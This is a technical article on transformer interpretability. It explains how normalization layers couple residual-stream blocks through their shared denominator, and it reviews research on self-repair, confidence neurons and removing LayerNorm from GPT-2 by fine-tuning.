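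The neuron now has edges to both dimensions of $B$. These edges reflect a real dependence, because the neuron's input before division is $2(x_1-\mu)+2(x_2-\mu)$, which equals $x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4$ since $4\mu$ is the sum of all four entries. Raising $x_3$ therefore lowers the input, even though the original matrix contains no weight from dimension 3. By contrast, the row $(2,-2,0,0)$ already has mean zero, so it stays the same. Mean subtraction doesn't affect a neuron that compares dimensions within its own block in this way.

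All the dimensions of $B$ enter with the same coefficient, so the neuron receives only their sum. In a wide model, the effect on the n-cut is small if the weights have random signs. With 768 dimensions, two equal blocks and independent, normally distributed weights, mean subtraction creates crossing edges that add up to about 2.6% of the weight inside the blocks, so a block-diagonal reading matrix ends up with an n-cut of about 0.05. The n-cut is much higher when the weights in each row mostly share a sign.

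Centring the writing matrices instead creates the same problem on the writing side. A neuron in $A$ that writes the column $(2,2,0,0)$ would then write $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which reaches into $B$. Once all the writes have mean zero, the reading matrices no longer need centring, because the rows $(2,2,0,0)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ give the same result on any vector with mean zero. TransformerLens centres both sides when its processing is on. This doesn't change the function, but a graph drawn from the result counts the same link twice, so whoever builds the graph should centre only one side.

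A network with LayerNorm can still keep its blocks if the writes to each block sum to zero within that block, because the overall mean is then always zero and subtracting it changes nothing. A researcher could enforce this in training by separately centring each block's part of every writing matrix and embedding vector, which removes one dimension per block. RMSNorm is simpler because it does not subtract a mean.

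Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) chose RMSNorm for this kind of reason in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every optimizer step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Their graph is much like the weight graph here. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels and individual reads from and writes to residual dimensions, and its edges are the nonzero weights. To find the circuit for a task, they remove as many nodes as they can while keeping the loss on that task below a target. At equal loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. One of the sparse circuits, which closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

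They give two reasons for using RMSNorm. First, zero keeps a special meaning in the residual stream. LayerNorm turns a zero entry into $-\mu/\sigma$ before the gain and bias, whereas RMSNorm leaves it at zero. Second, they can fold the normalization weights into the attention and MLP matrices without changing the number of nonzero weights. Folding in LayerNorm's mean subtraction would increase that number. Most of their models have 2,048 residual dimensions, and a row whose only nonzero weights are two 1s has a mean of about 0.001. Subtracting that mean would make all 2,048 entries nonzero. They also use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the final gain folds into the unembedding matrix only.

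The number of nonzero weights has an advantage over the n-cut, because multiplying columns by gains can't change it unless a gain is zero. But like the n-cut, it leaves out the denominator. Gao and colleagues remove reads immediately after the RMSNorm by fixing them at their average value, which doesn't affect the denominator. Removing a write does, because the next RMSNorm computes its denominator from the stream, which includes that write.

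### One function, many graphs

Even after a correct fold, a transformer's weights aren't unique, and one remaining freedom is scale. If the embedding, every writing matrix and every output bias are multiplied by the same number $c$, the whole stream and each denominator scale by $c$, so the layers receive exactly the same inputs as before, provided the small constant $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $c^2$. The reading edges stay the same but the writing edges become $c$ times as heavy, which can change the n-cut.

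Suppose the reading matrices have a weight of 10 inside each of two blocks and nothing between them, while the writing matrices have 10 inside each block and 4 between them. Each volume is $2\cdot20+4=44$, so the n-cut is $8/44$, or 0.18. If all writes are scaled to a tenth, each block has 11 inside and 0.4 between, and the n-cut drops to 0.04. This is another form of the evasion by gains, and folding doesn't prevent it. Computing the n-cut separately for reading and writing matrices prevents it, because $c$ then cancels. Rescaling doesn't affect an n-cut of exactly zero, so the problem arises only for small, nonzero values.

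The stream can also rotate. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, which changes directions but no lengths. Then $\mathrm{RMS}(Qx)=\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, and a folded reading matrix $W'$ satisfies

$$W'Q^{\top}\,\frac{Qx}{\mathrm{RMS}(Qx)}=W'\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}.$$

The model computes the same function if we multiply the embedding and every writing matrix on the left by $Q$ and replace every reading matrix $W'$ with $W'Q^{\top}$. Elhage and colleagues described this freedom without considering normalization, and folding in the gains extends it to models with RMSNorm. It would fail with the gains still in place, because multiplying each dimension by its own gain and then rotating isn't the same as rotating first. The rotation also works for a model with LayerNorm once its writing matrices have been centred. The compression method SliceGPT uses this property, called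 computational invariance, to rotate the stream so that the least important directions line up with single dimensions, which it then deletes.

A rotation can change the graph substantially. If two neurons each read a different dimension with weight 1, the reading matrix is the identity and the n-cut is 0. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees gives every entry of the matrix a size of 0.71, so each neuron reads equally from both dimensions and the n-cut rises to 1.

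Rescaling can lower a modularity penalty without removing any connection between the blocks, because a crossing edge with a smaller weight is still a connection. But if a rotation makes every matrix block-diagonal, no weight connects the two groups of rotated dimensions, and this separation is a real property of the model. So an n-cut of zero in any one basis shows that the weights separate. Training with a modularity penalty can rotate the weights into a better basis without increasing the loss.

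Attention heads add a smaller ambiguity. According to TransformerLens, a head's behaviour depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, and the same is true of its value and output matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, doubling the value matrix and halving the output matrix doubles the head's value-reading edges and halves its writing edges. The library has an experimental option that uses the singular value decomposition to pick one standard pair. If the matrices have full rank, switching between pairs with the same product can't make a head read from a residual dimension that it didn't read from before, so it can change the size of the n-cut but can't make a zero n-cut nonzero.

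If the graph includes the vocabulary, the unembedding weights can also be shifted without changing the predicted probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so for each residual dimension, one can add a constant to all the weights that connect it to vocabulary items. TransformerLens does this to give these weights a mean of zero. If the vocabulary is divided between blocks, this shift creates crossing edges that have no effect on any prediction.

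*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) gives some evidence for trusting the graph that training produces over the many equivalent ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deleted single nonzero MLP weights, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. They then tested each rule on held-out text. In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the sampled weights passed the strictest test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. If the sparse model's basis were arbitrary, we would not expect its single weights to be easier to describe. The two models also differ in many other ways, including their training text, but a second comparison between sparse and dense models with the same architecture and training text gave 9.6%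 and 1.5%. This suggests that a strong preference for zeros during training picks out a meaningful basis. The results don't show whether a modularity penalty would do the same, since it rewards blocks and is unaffected by rotations within a block.

### Checking a fold with numbers

A single neuron is enough to test the formulas by hand. Take

$$x=(7,-1,1,1),\quad \gamma=(1,2,1,1),\quad \beta=(0,0.5,0,0),\quad W=(2,1,0,0),\quad b=1.$$

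The mean of $x$ is 2 and the standard deviation is 3. LayerNorm therefore gives about $(1.67,\,-1.5,\,-0.33,\,-0.33)$, and the neuron's input is $2\cdot1.67-1.5+1=2.83$.

In the folded version, the new bias is $1+0.5=1.5$. The gains turn the row into $(2,2,0,0)$, and subtracting its mean gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The product of this row with $x$ is 4, so the output is again $4/3+1.5=2.83$. A typical mistake is to compute the bias from the row that already contains the gains, which gives an output of 3.33. Another is to divide by the root mean square of $x$, which is 3.61, instead of its standard deviation, which gives an output of 2.61. If the stream had been centred beforehand, it would hold $(5,-3,-1,-1)$, whose root mean square is 3, and both the centred and the uncentred row would give 4.

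A fold of a whole model can be checked by running the original and folded versions on the same text and comparing their next-token log-probabilities. Raw logits will differ if the fold also centred the unembedding. The model should be trained or have random gains and biases, because TransformerLens initializes all gains to 1 and all biases to 0, and a fold that omits them would then pass. Single or double precision is best, and the library warns against processing weights at lower precision. Mixture-of-experts models are particularly sensitive because a rounding error can send a token to a different expert. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. If the two versions disagree by more than rounding explains, applying the folding steps one at a time will locate the fault. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing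 module* automates such tests.

Matching outputs don't prove that the graph-building code uses the folded weights. One way to test this is to pick a few residual dimensions at random in the original model, multiply their gains in a given normalization layer by 10, and divide their columns by 10 in every matrix that reads that layer. Rebuilding the graph should then leave every edge weight unchanged, up to rounding.

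## Measuring how much passes through the denominator in a trained model

The shared denominator allows any block to rescale any other, but the effect may be large or negligible in a particular model. Two measurements that help to gauge it need only ordinary forward passes: how much each denominator varies from token to token, and what share of the squared length each block holds. The most direct test is to run the model twice with a block deleted, once letting it recompute its denominators and once holding them at their original values, and compare the results.

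### Variation from token to token

A denominator that is the same at every token carries no information from one block to another. One can measure how close a model comes to this by running it on a large sample of text, recording the denominator of every normalization layer at every token, and comparing the standard deviation of each layer's denominator with its mean.

A few special tokens can dominate the result. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the residual vector at the first position is typically close to ten times as long as at other positions. The largest jump comes from attention in layer 3, which increases the vector's length from about 500 to 3,600. End-of-text tokens, which separate documents, also have consistently larger denominators in GPT-2 models. If 511 tokens have identical denominators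 and one more has a denominator ten times as large, the standard deviation across all 512 is 39% of the mean. It is better to report special tokens separately and give percentiles for the rest. In Llama models, full stops and other delimiters may need the same treatment, because massive activations also appear at those tokens.

At ordinary positions GPT-2's denominator varies much less, so its average is a reasonable first substitute. But the remaining variation may still matter. When Baroni and colleagues replaced all the denominators with averages at once, the model broke beyond repair, although the first token alone might explain this.

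A large spread doesn't prove that the blocks affect each other, since block $A$ could be causing all of it. To isolate the part due to block $B$, replace $B$'s squared length with its average over tokens, written with a bar:

$$\tilde r=\sqrt{\frac{|x_A|^2+\overline{|x_B|^2}}{d}}.$$

This is the denominator $A$ would have if $B$ always had the same length. The ratio $\tilde r/r$ measures how much the variation in $B$'s length rescales $A$'s input at each token.

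### Shares of squared length

A small spread doesn't prove that the blocks are independent either, because a denominator that is stable on normal text can still shift when someone deletes a block. Deleting $B$ multiplies everything else by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is $B$'s share of the squared length. The table gives three invented cases.

| Behaviour of block $B$ | Spread of $r$ | $B$'s share | $A$'s input after deleting $B$ |
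|---|---|---|---|
| As long as $A$, with both lengths constant | 0 | 50% | ×1.41 at every token |
| Grows as $A$ shrinks, so the total stays constant | 0 | 25–75% | ×1.15 to ×2 |
| Zero except at one token in 1,000, where it is three times as long as $A$ | 7% of the mean | 0%, or 90% at the rare token | ×1, or ×3.16 at the rare token |

The last case, which assumes that $A$'s length is constant, matters for anyone who wants to confine dangerous knowledge to one block and delete it. A block that is active only on a rare subject will look harmless in a sample of general text, so the sample should include text on that subject.

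The whole distribution of shares is also useful, because the deletion factor rises steeply as a share approaches 100%. If a block holds 10% of the squared length at half the tokens and 90% at the rest, the average factor is 2.1, while the factor calculated from the average share of 50% is 1.41.

For LayerNorm, the shares should come from the vector after mean subtraction, and if the subtraction mixes blocks, deleting one also changes the mean. Attention heads in an ordinary model are harder to deal with than blocks, because a head writes to the same dimensions as everything else. If a head's output is $c$ and the residual vector is $x$, removing the output changes the denominator from $r$ to $r'$, where

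$$\frac{r'}{r}=\sqrt{1-\frac{2\,c\cdot x}{|x|^2}+\frac{|c|^2}{|x|^2}}.$$

Suppose a component $c$ of the vector $x$ is a tenth as long as $x$. If $c$ is at right angles to the rest of the vector, removing it lowers the denominator by 0.5%. If $c$ is at 60 degrees to $x$, the drop is 4.6%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report a drop of around 5% for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Their explanation is that components are often correlated, so when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components are probably pushing in the same direction.

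Shares predict only the immediate change at one normalization layer, and not the changes that follow in later layers and their denominators.

### Deleting a block with the denominators frozen

To include these later changes, run the model three times on the same text:

1. Run the intact model and store the denominator of every normalization layer at every token.
2. Delete block $B$ and let the model recompute its denominators.
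3. Delete $B$ again, but use the stored denominators.

The difference between the second and third runs is the effect of the denominators. In a block-diagonal RMSNorm network where each attention head lies inside one block, the third run should reproduce $A$'s original activations up to rounding. If it does, every change to $A$ in the second run must come through the denominators. If it doesn't, either some weights still connect the blocks or the code left a shared normalization layer unfrozen. The final logits will differ from the original even in the third run if $B$ contributes to them directly.

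It isn't enough to freeze only the last normalization layer, because $B$ can also rescale the inputs to $A$'s attention heads and neurons on the way. But the last layer is a useful special case, since its effect on the logits has an exact formula. Interpretability researchers often estimate a component's direct contribution to a logit by freezing the final denominator, a method called direct logit attribution. Let $w$ be the folded unembedding weights for the correct token, and let $\ell=w\cdot x/r$ be its logit apart from any constant bias. The frozen estimate and the true direct effect of a head's output $c$ are

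$$E_{\text{frozen}}=\frac{w\cdot c}{r},\qquad E_{\text{true}}=\frac{w\cdot x}{r}-\frac{w\cdot(x-c)}{r'}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

$$E_{\text{frozen}}-E_{\text{true}}=\left(\frac{r}{r'}-1\right)\left(\ell-E_{\text{frozen}}\right).$$

The change in the denominator rescales the rest of the logit, so a small change can cause a large error. If a head seems to contribute 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it lowers the denominator from $r$ to $r'$ with $r/r'=1.02$, the error is $0.02\times9.5=0.19$ and the true effect is only 0.31.

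Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, a large text dataset. They divided the average absolute error by the average absolute true effect:

$$\text{NMAE}=\frac{\text{mean}\,|E_{\text{frozen}}-E_{\text{true}}|}{\text{mean}\,|E_{\text{true}}|}\times100\%.$$

The error was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. A copy of the model fine-tuned with its normalization intact had an error of 58%. Without LayerNorm, the error is zero, as the formula implies.

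The 49% is an error relative to the heads' direct effects, which are often small, so it doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's behaviour passes through the denominator. The measurement also uses only the correct token's logit. Part of the change in that logit may be a shift shared by all tokens, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Subtracting the average logit first, as Rushing and Nanda do, removes this shift.

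### Self-repair

The same arithmetic explains part of self-repair, in which ablating a component often lowers the correct logit by less than the component seemed to contribute. In the example above, the head seems to contribute 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.31 because the smaller denominator amplifies the remaining contributions. This happens without any other component taking over the head's function.

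Rushing and Nanda had expected later attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. They ablated individual heads in models including GPT-2 Small and Medium, three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens of The Pile for most of them. They usually replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. If this changes the head's frozen contribution by $\Delta E$, and no later layer responds, the logit changes by

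$$\Delta\ell=\left(\frac{r}{r'}-1\right)\ell+\frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta E.$$

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit. Pythia-160M allows a clean test of this term because its attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalization follows the last attention layer. The test used one head, chosen because it shows the effect well, and the 2% of tokens where that head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with output from other text shrank the denominator at 91% of these tokens, replacing it with the head's average output did so at 99%, and setting it to zero did so at all of them. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been contributing to it.

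"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that LayerNorm compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. This number is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and each token's value was limited to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. The paper also uses 30% for the share of self-repair due to LayerNorm, which is a different quantity. It describes the estimate as directional, so the result is good evidence that the effect exists but not of its size.

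In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to supply "Mary". Removing them reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. To find backups, the researchers scored every other head by how much more its removal mattered once the three were gone.

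They then repeated the ablations with the denominators held at their original values. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average change for the other heads became negative. The probability that a randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head therefore rose from 0.941 to 0.983. So most of the backup behaviour was real, but recomputing the denominator had also made many unrelated heads look more important, as one would expect from a factor that multiplies everything.

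Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a much smaller effect in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether a statement was true. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and replaced their activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Other neurons then shifted in favor of the original answer. Renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the shifts the team checked.

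The type of intervention probably accounts for much of the difference. Swapping the activations of one or two neurons for naturally occurring values barely changes the length of the residual vector. Setting a head to zero changes it more, and deleting a large block could change it more still. The 4.5% figure therefore can't predict what happens when someone deletes an eighth or half of the residual dimensions. The denominator's contribution has to be measured for the model and deletion in question. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B, separating repair into a part from final normalization, a part from backup components, and a part from heads that stop suppressing the answer.

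Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation, because ablation can push a model into states that no input would produce. This is good advice for studying what a head does. If the goal is to delete a block and use what remains, the run with recomputed denominators is the relevant one, since the edited model will recompute them. The frozen run shows how much of the resulting damage a different normalization might have prevented. However, it also distorts the result, because it divides a shortened vector by a denominator computed for a longer one. In a network that isn't block-diagonal, this can give later layers unusually small inputs.

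Testing with gradients takes less computation, but it can miss the coupling. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) examines which residual dimensions matter for repairing a vision-language model's answers about corrupted images. It compares their rankings before and after the final RMSNorm, using the Jacobian to carry directions back through the normalization. The top 500 dimensions overlapped by 94% and the top 1,280 by 97%, so the shared denominator made little difference to which dimensions ranked highest. But the Jacobian spreads the coupling over many tiny entries, so a ranking can stay almost unchanged even when one block rescales another as a whole.

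### Neurons that work through the denominator

Confidence neurons, also called entropy neurons, are evidence that models use the denominator in normal operation, whereas self-repair could be an accident that appears only when researchers interfere with a model. These neurons sit in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, yet they hardly change any logit directly. Weight decay would probably shrink these weights if they weren't useful.

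*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how confidence neurons work. The unembedding matrix maps a few directions in the residual stream to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768, and confidence neurons write almost entirely to them. When such a neuron fires more strongly, it typically lengthens the residual vector while adding almost nothing to the logits. This raises the denominator in the final normalization, which shrinks all the logits towards zero by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the prediction becomes less certain.

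Suppose three tokens have logits of 3, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If a neuron raises the denominator by 50%, the logits become 2, 0.67 and 0, and the probabilities become 71%, 19% and 10%. The first token is still the most likely, but the loss is now lower if one of the other two is correct.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the final denominator free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with it frozen. The share of a neuron's effect that depends on the denominator is then

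$$1-\frac{\text{effect with the denominator frozen}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the effects with and without freezing the denominator didn't differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained after freezing. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

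They also found that GPT-2 Small uses one of these neurons when text repeats. They repeated passages of 100 tokens, so that the model could predict the second copy with high confidence by looking back at the first. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions during the second copy fell by up to 70%. Entropy measures uncertainty, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Its activation depended on induction heads, the attention heads that detect repeated text. When they disabled three of these heads together, the neuron's activation returned almost to its level during the first copy. Information about repetition therefore passed from the attention heads to the neuron, and then through the denominator to every logit.

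This could defeat an attempt to separate a network into independent blocks. A neuron in block $B$ might write only to dimensions that the unembedding ignores. In a graph that includes the vocabulary, those dimensions have almost no edges to the vocabulary nodes, but the neuron could still control the model's confidence in an answer from block $A$ through the final denominator. The evidence covers only that denominator, because Stolfo and colleagues studied last-layer neurons to rule out effects through other layers. It is still unknown whether models use earlier denominators in the same way.

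Confidence neurons also show why loss alone is a poor measure of the difference between frozen and recomputed runs. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the entropy of the predictions fell by more than 3%, but the loss changed by only about 0.1%. Lower confidence reduces the loss on tokens the model gets wrong and raises it on tokens it gets right, so the two effects partly cancel in the average. Comparing the full predicted distributions token by token avoids this. For a modular network, comparing $A$'s activations at every layer is also useful, because the coupling may change them on some tokens without affecting the predictions in the test text.

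## Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 by fine-tuning

If every normalization layer divided by a fixed number, no block could rescale another. A LayerNorm with a frozen scale computes

$$\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta,$$

where the constant $\bar\sigma$ is usually the average of $\sigma$ over many tokens. This is a linear map plus a bias, so the whole layer, including the factor $1/\bar\sigma$, now folds into the matrix that reads it.

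If all the folded matrices are block-diagonal and each attention head lies inside one block, the blocks are independent until the unembedding adds up their logits. Swapping in the constants breaks a trained model, but GPT-2 models can adapt to them through fine-tuning.

### One layer at a time

Heimersheim first showed this in 2024 with GPT-2 Small. He ran the model on 16 prompts from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and averaged each layer's standard deviation over the tokens. He then fine-tuned the model on OpenWebText and froze the normalization layers one by one as training went on, in this order:

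1. the normalization before each MLP, from the first layer to the last
2. the normalization that supplies the queries and keys in each attention layer
3. the normalization that supplies the values
4. the final normalization before the unembedding

In GPT-2, the same LayerNorm before attention supplies the queries, keys and values. Heimersheim split it into one for queries and keys and one for values, because the model was more sensitive to freezing the scale of the values. A likely reason is that attention weights always sum to one, which limits the damage from badly scaled queries and keys, while badly scaled values go straight into the residual stream.

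The first token and end-of-text tokens have much larger standard deviations than the rest, so he gave them a second constant and removed it near the end. In his best run, the model trained for 200 steps with LayerNorm intact. He then froze LayerNorm in one layer every 20 steps, or every 30 for the values, and reached the final normalization at step 1,040. He had removed the special constants by step 1,160, and the run ended at step 1,200. At 491,520 tokens per step, the run used about 590 million tokens. Most of his runs were slightly shorter, at around 500 million tokens, and took about two hours on one GPU.

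The LN-free model reached a cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) of 3.000 on OpenWebText, while a copy fine-tuned on the same schedule with LayerNorm intact reached 2.966. The gap of 0.034 means the LN-free model gives the correct token about 3% less probability on a typical prediction. On The Pile, the loss was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, the LN-free model scored 29.5% and the copy with LayerNorm scored 30.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so this test is a weak measure of a model of this size.

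The model without LayerNorm should be compared with the fine-tuned copy. The original GPT-2 Small, without any fine-tuning, scores 3.095 on OpenWebText, so comparing against it would make removing LayerNorm look like an improvement.

Heimersheim estimates that a loss gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters at the same compute budget. He doesn't expect anyone to accept such a gap in a production model. More training didn't close it. With a constant learning rate, a run without LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.014 after 1,000 steps and another reached 3.010 after 2,450, while the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm improved from 2.989 at 1,000 steps to 2.978 at 2,000. In the two runs with a falling learning rate, the loss began to rise towards the end, long after the last LayerNorm removal, and Heimersheim has no explanation.

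### Why freezing every layer at once fails

When Heimersheim froze all the LayerNorm layers at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and further training didn't fix it. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary items would give a loss of only 10.8, so the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

A normalization layer corrects errors made before it. Suppose a token's vector is 20% longer than usual. LayerNorm rescales it, so the next layer receives an input of normal size and adds its normal output, and the excess becomes a smaller part of the growing vector. With a frozen scale, the next layer's input is 20% too large, so its output tends to be too large as well, and the vector is still too long when it reaches the following layer. At the first token of GPT-2 Medium, where the vector can be ten times as long as elsewhere, a scale averaged over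 ordinary tokens would make the inputs ten times too large.

The constants also go out of date, because they come from the intact model and the later standard deviations shift once the early layers' outputs change. If only one LayerNorm is frozen, the ones after it still rescale their inputs to standard size, which limits the damage and lets gradient descent repair it. Heimersheim's runs fit this account. In one run he froze all the MLP and attention normalizations at step 50, and the loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1. Even in the gradual runs, the loss sometimes jumped to about 20 before recovering.

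### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the larger GPT-2 models, up to XL with 1.5 billion parameters. The 2024 procedure worked on Medium, but gradients exploded on Large and XL, especially while they were removing the normalization of the values. They attributed this to a mismatch between the frozen standard deviation and the actual one, and made two changes to reduce the mismatch.

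They stopped recording the averages in advance and instead computed them during fine-tuning as an exponential moving average, which gives recent batches more weight. An average from one small batch wasn't reliable enough. They also added a term to the training loss that evens out the standard deviations at the final normalization:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{even}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\left(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma\right)^2.$$

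Here $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_t$ over the tokens in the batch, excluding first tokens, end-of-text tokens and padding. If every $\sigma_t$ equals $\hat\sigma$, replacing the denominator with its average changes nothing. So this term trains the model to remove the variation in $\sigma_t$ before the scale is frozen.

The team also found that the 2024 code hadn't applied the first token's special constant correctly. Fixing the bug made the LayerNorm removals smoother, but removing the constant at the end then almost always ruined the model. The schedules for the published models don't include that step.

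Those schedules are short. Small loses its last LayerNorm at step 104 of 300, and XL at step 722 of 800. At about half a million tokens per step, the full runs use 150 million tokens for Small and 400 million for XL, which has twelve times as many parameters. Compute increases more than the token count, from 1.5 GPU-hours for Small to 26 for XL.

The table shows the losses of the LN-free models and of copies fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm. The last column uses a version of The Pile that excludes sequences containing tokens missing from OpenWebText.

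| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText, with LayerNorm | OpenWebText, LN-free | Gap | Gap on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 | +0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 | +0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 | +0.009 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

The gap is always positive and doesn't grow with model size. For GPT-2 Small, it is twice the gap in Heimersheim's best run, which used four times as many steps. Some gaps that Baroni and colleagues quote are larger because they compare the LN-free models with the original GPT-2 models. For GPT-2 Large on the filtered Pile, that comparison gives 0.081, but nearly 0.073 of this also appears in the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm, so that part comes from fine-tuning on OpenWebText.

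Without the filter, the LN-free XL model had an average loss of 130 on 10,000 sequences from The Pile, compared with 2.47 for the copy with LayerNorm. Three sequences caused the difference. They contain characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. The loss on single tokens reached 5 million. In one of the sequences, a file of program code, the loss jumped to several hundred thousand partway through and stayed high, probably because later tokens attended to the ones that had gone wrong.

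LayerNorm rules out failures of this size because it bounds the logits. Apart from the fixed bias, a token's logit cannot exceed $\sqrt d$ times the length of its folded unembedding weights, whatever the residual vector. Freezing the scale removes this limit. The LN-free XL model's median loss on the same data was close to normal, so an evaluation on typical text would not reveal the problem. Anyone using an LN-free model to isolate knowledge of a rare subject should also test it on rare text.

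### What changes inside the models

The LN-free models are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from probably 0.019 to 0.034. The July 2025 version of the paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019, but that is outside the reported confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.

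Some of the overconfidence may arise because the confidence neurons, which lower the model's certainty by raising the final LayerNorm's denominator, no longer work. The three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium remain in the LN-free version, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changes the loss because the denominator is now constant. Ordinary fine-tuning with LayerNorm also weakened these neurons, for reasons the team can't explain, and they already mattered less in the larger models. The team suspects the overconfidence has other causes too.

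The first token's vector is also no longer unusually long. In GPT-2 Medium, its length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to other tokens, instead of rising to 3,600. This happened even in runs without the loss term that evens out standard deviations. Freezing the scale creates training pressure against such long vectors, since they now reach the next layer at full size.

Attention to the first token fell only moderately rather than collapsing as well, even though researchers have linked the two. In the original Medium model, 55% of the attention heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention, compared with 45% in the LN-free model. So the model has other ways to single out that position.

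Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, although the team had expected it to improve both this method and direct logit attribution. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients, which takes much less compute. LayerNorm seemed a likely source of error because its gradient is zero along the residual vector. But on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, the average difference in error across layers between the LN-free GPT-2 Small and the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm was −0.026, slightly in favor of the copy with LayerNorm, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining nonlinearities, in attention and the MLPs, must cause most of the error. A gradient-based test for links between blocks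 can therefore be wrong even in a model without normalization.

### TaperNorm: one gate for all layers

Kanavalau and colleagues avoid the layer-by-layer schedule. Their method, TaperNorm, blends each normalization layer into a fixed map. In its LayerNorm version, a layer computes

$$\beta+g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(x-\mu).$$

All the layers being removed share one gate $g$. It starts at 1, which gives ordinary LayerNorm, and falls smoothly to 0, which leaves only the fixed map. When $g$ starts to fall, the gains $\tilde\gamma$ are a copy of $\gamma$, and both sets continue to train. Each layer's constant $c$ is also fixed at that point, at the value that minimizes the squared difference between the two branches.

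If all gains are 1, this constant is the average of $\sigma$ divided by the average of $\sigma^2$, so tokens with large $\sigma$ influence it heavily. For example, with 511 tokens at $\sigma=1$ and one at $\sigma=10$, the least-squares constant is 0.85, whereas dividing by the average standard deviation would multiply $x-\mu$ by 0.98. The tokens with $\sigma=1$ would then start with inputs 15% too small in the fixed branch, though training can correct this through $\tilde\gamma$.

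The method changes all layers together without breaking the model because each change is small. Consider a token with twice the usual standard deviation. With $c=1$, the fixed branch's output for this token is twice the normal size, but at $g=0.9$ the blended output is only 1.1 times normal. The model can adjust to that before the gate falls further. Heimersheim had briefly tried a similar blend in 2024 and suggested it as a way to reduce the jumps in loss.

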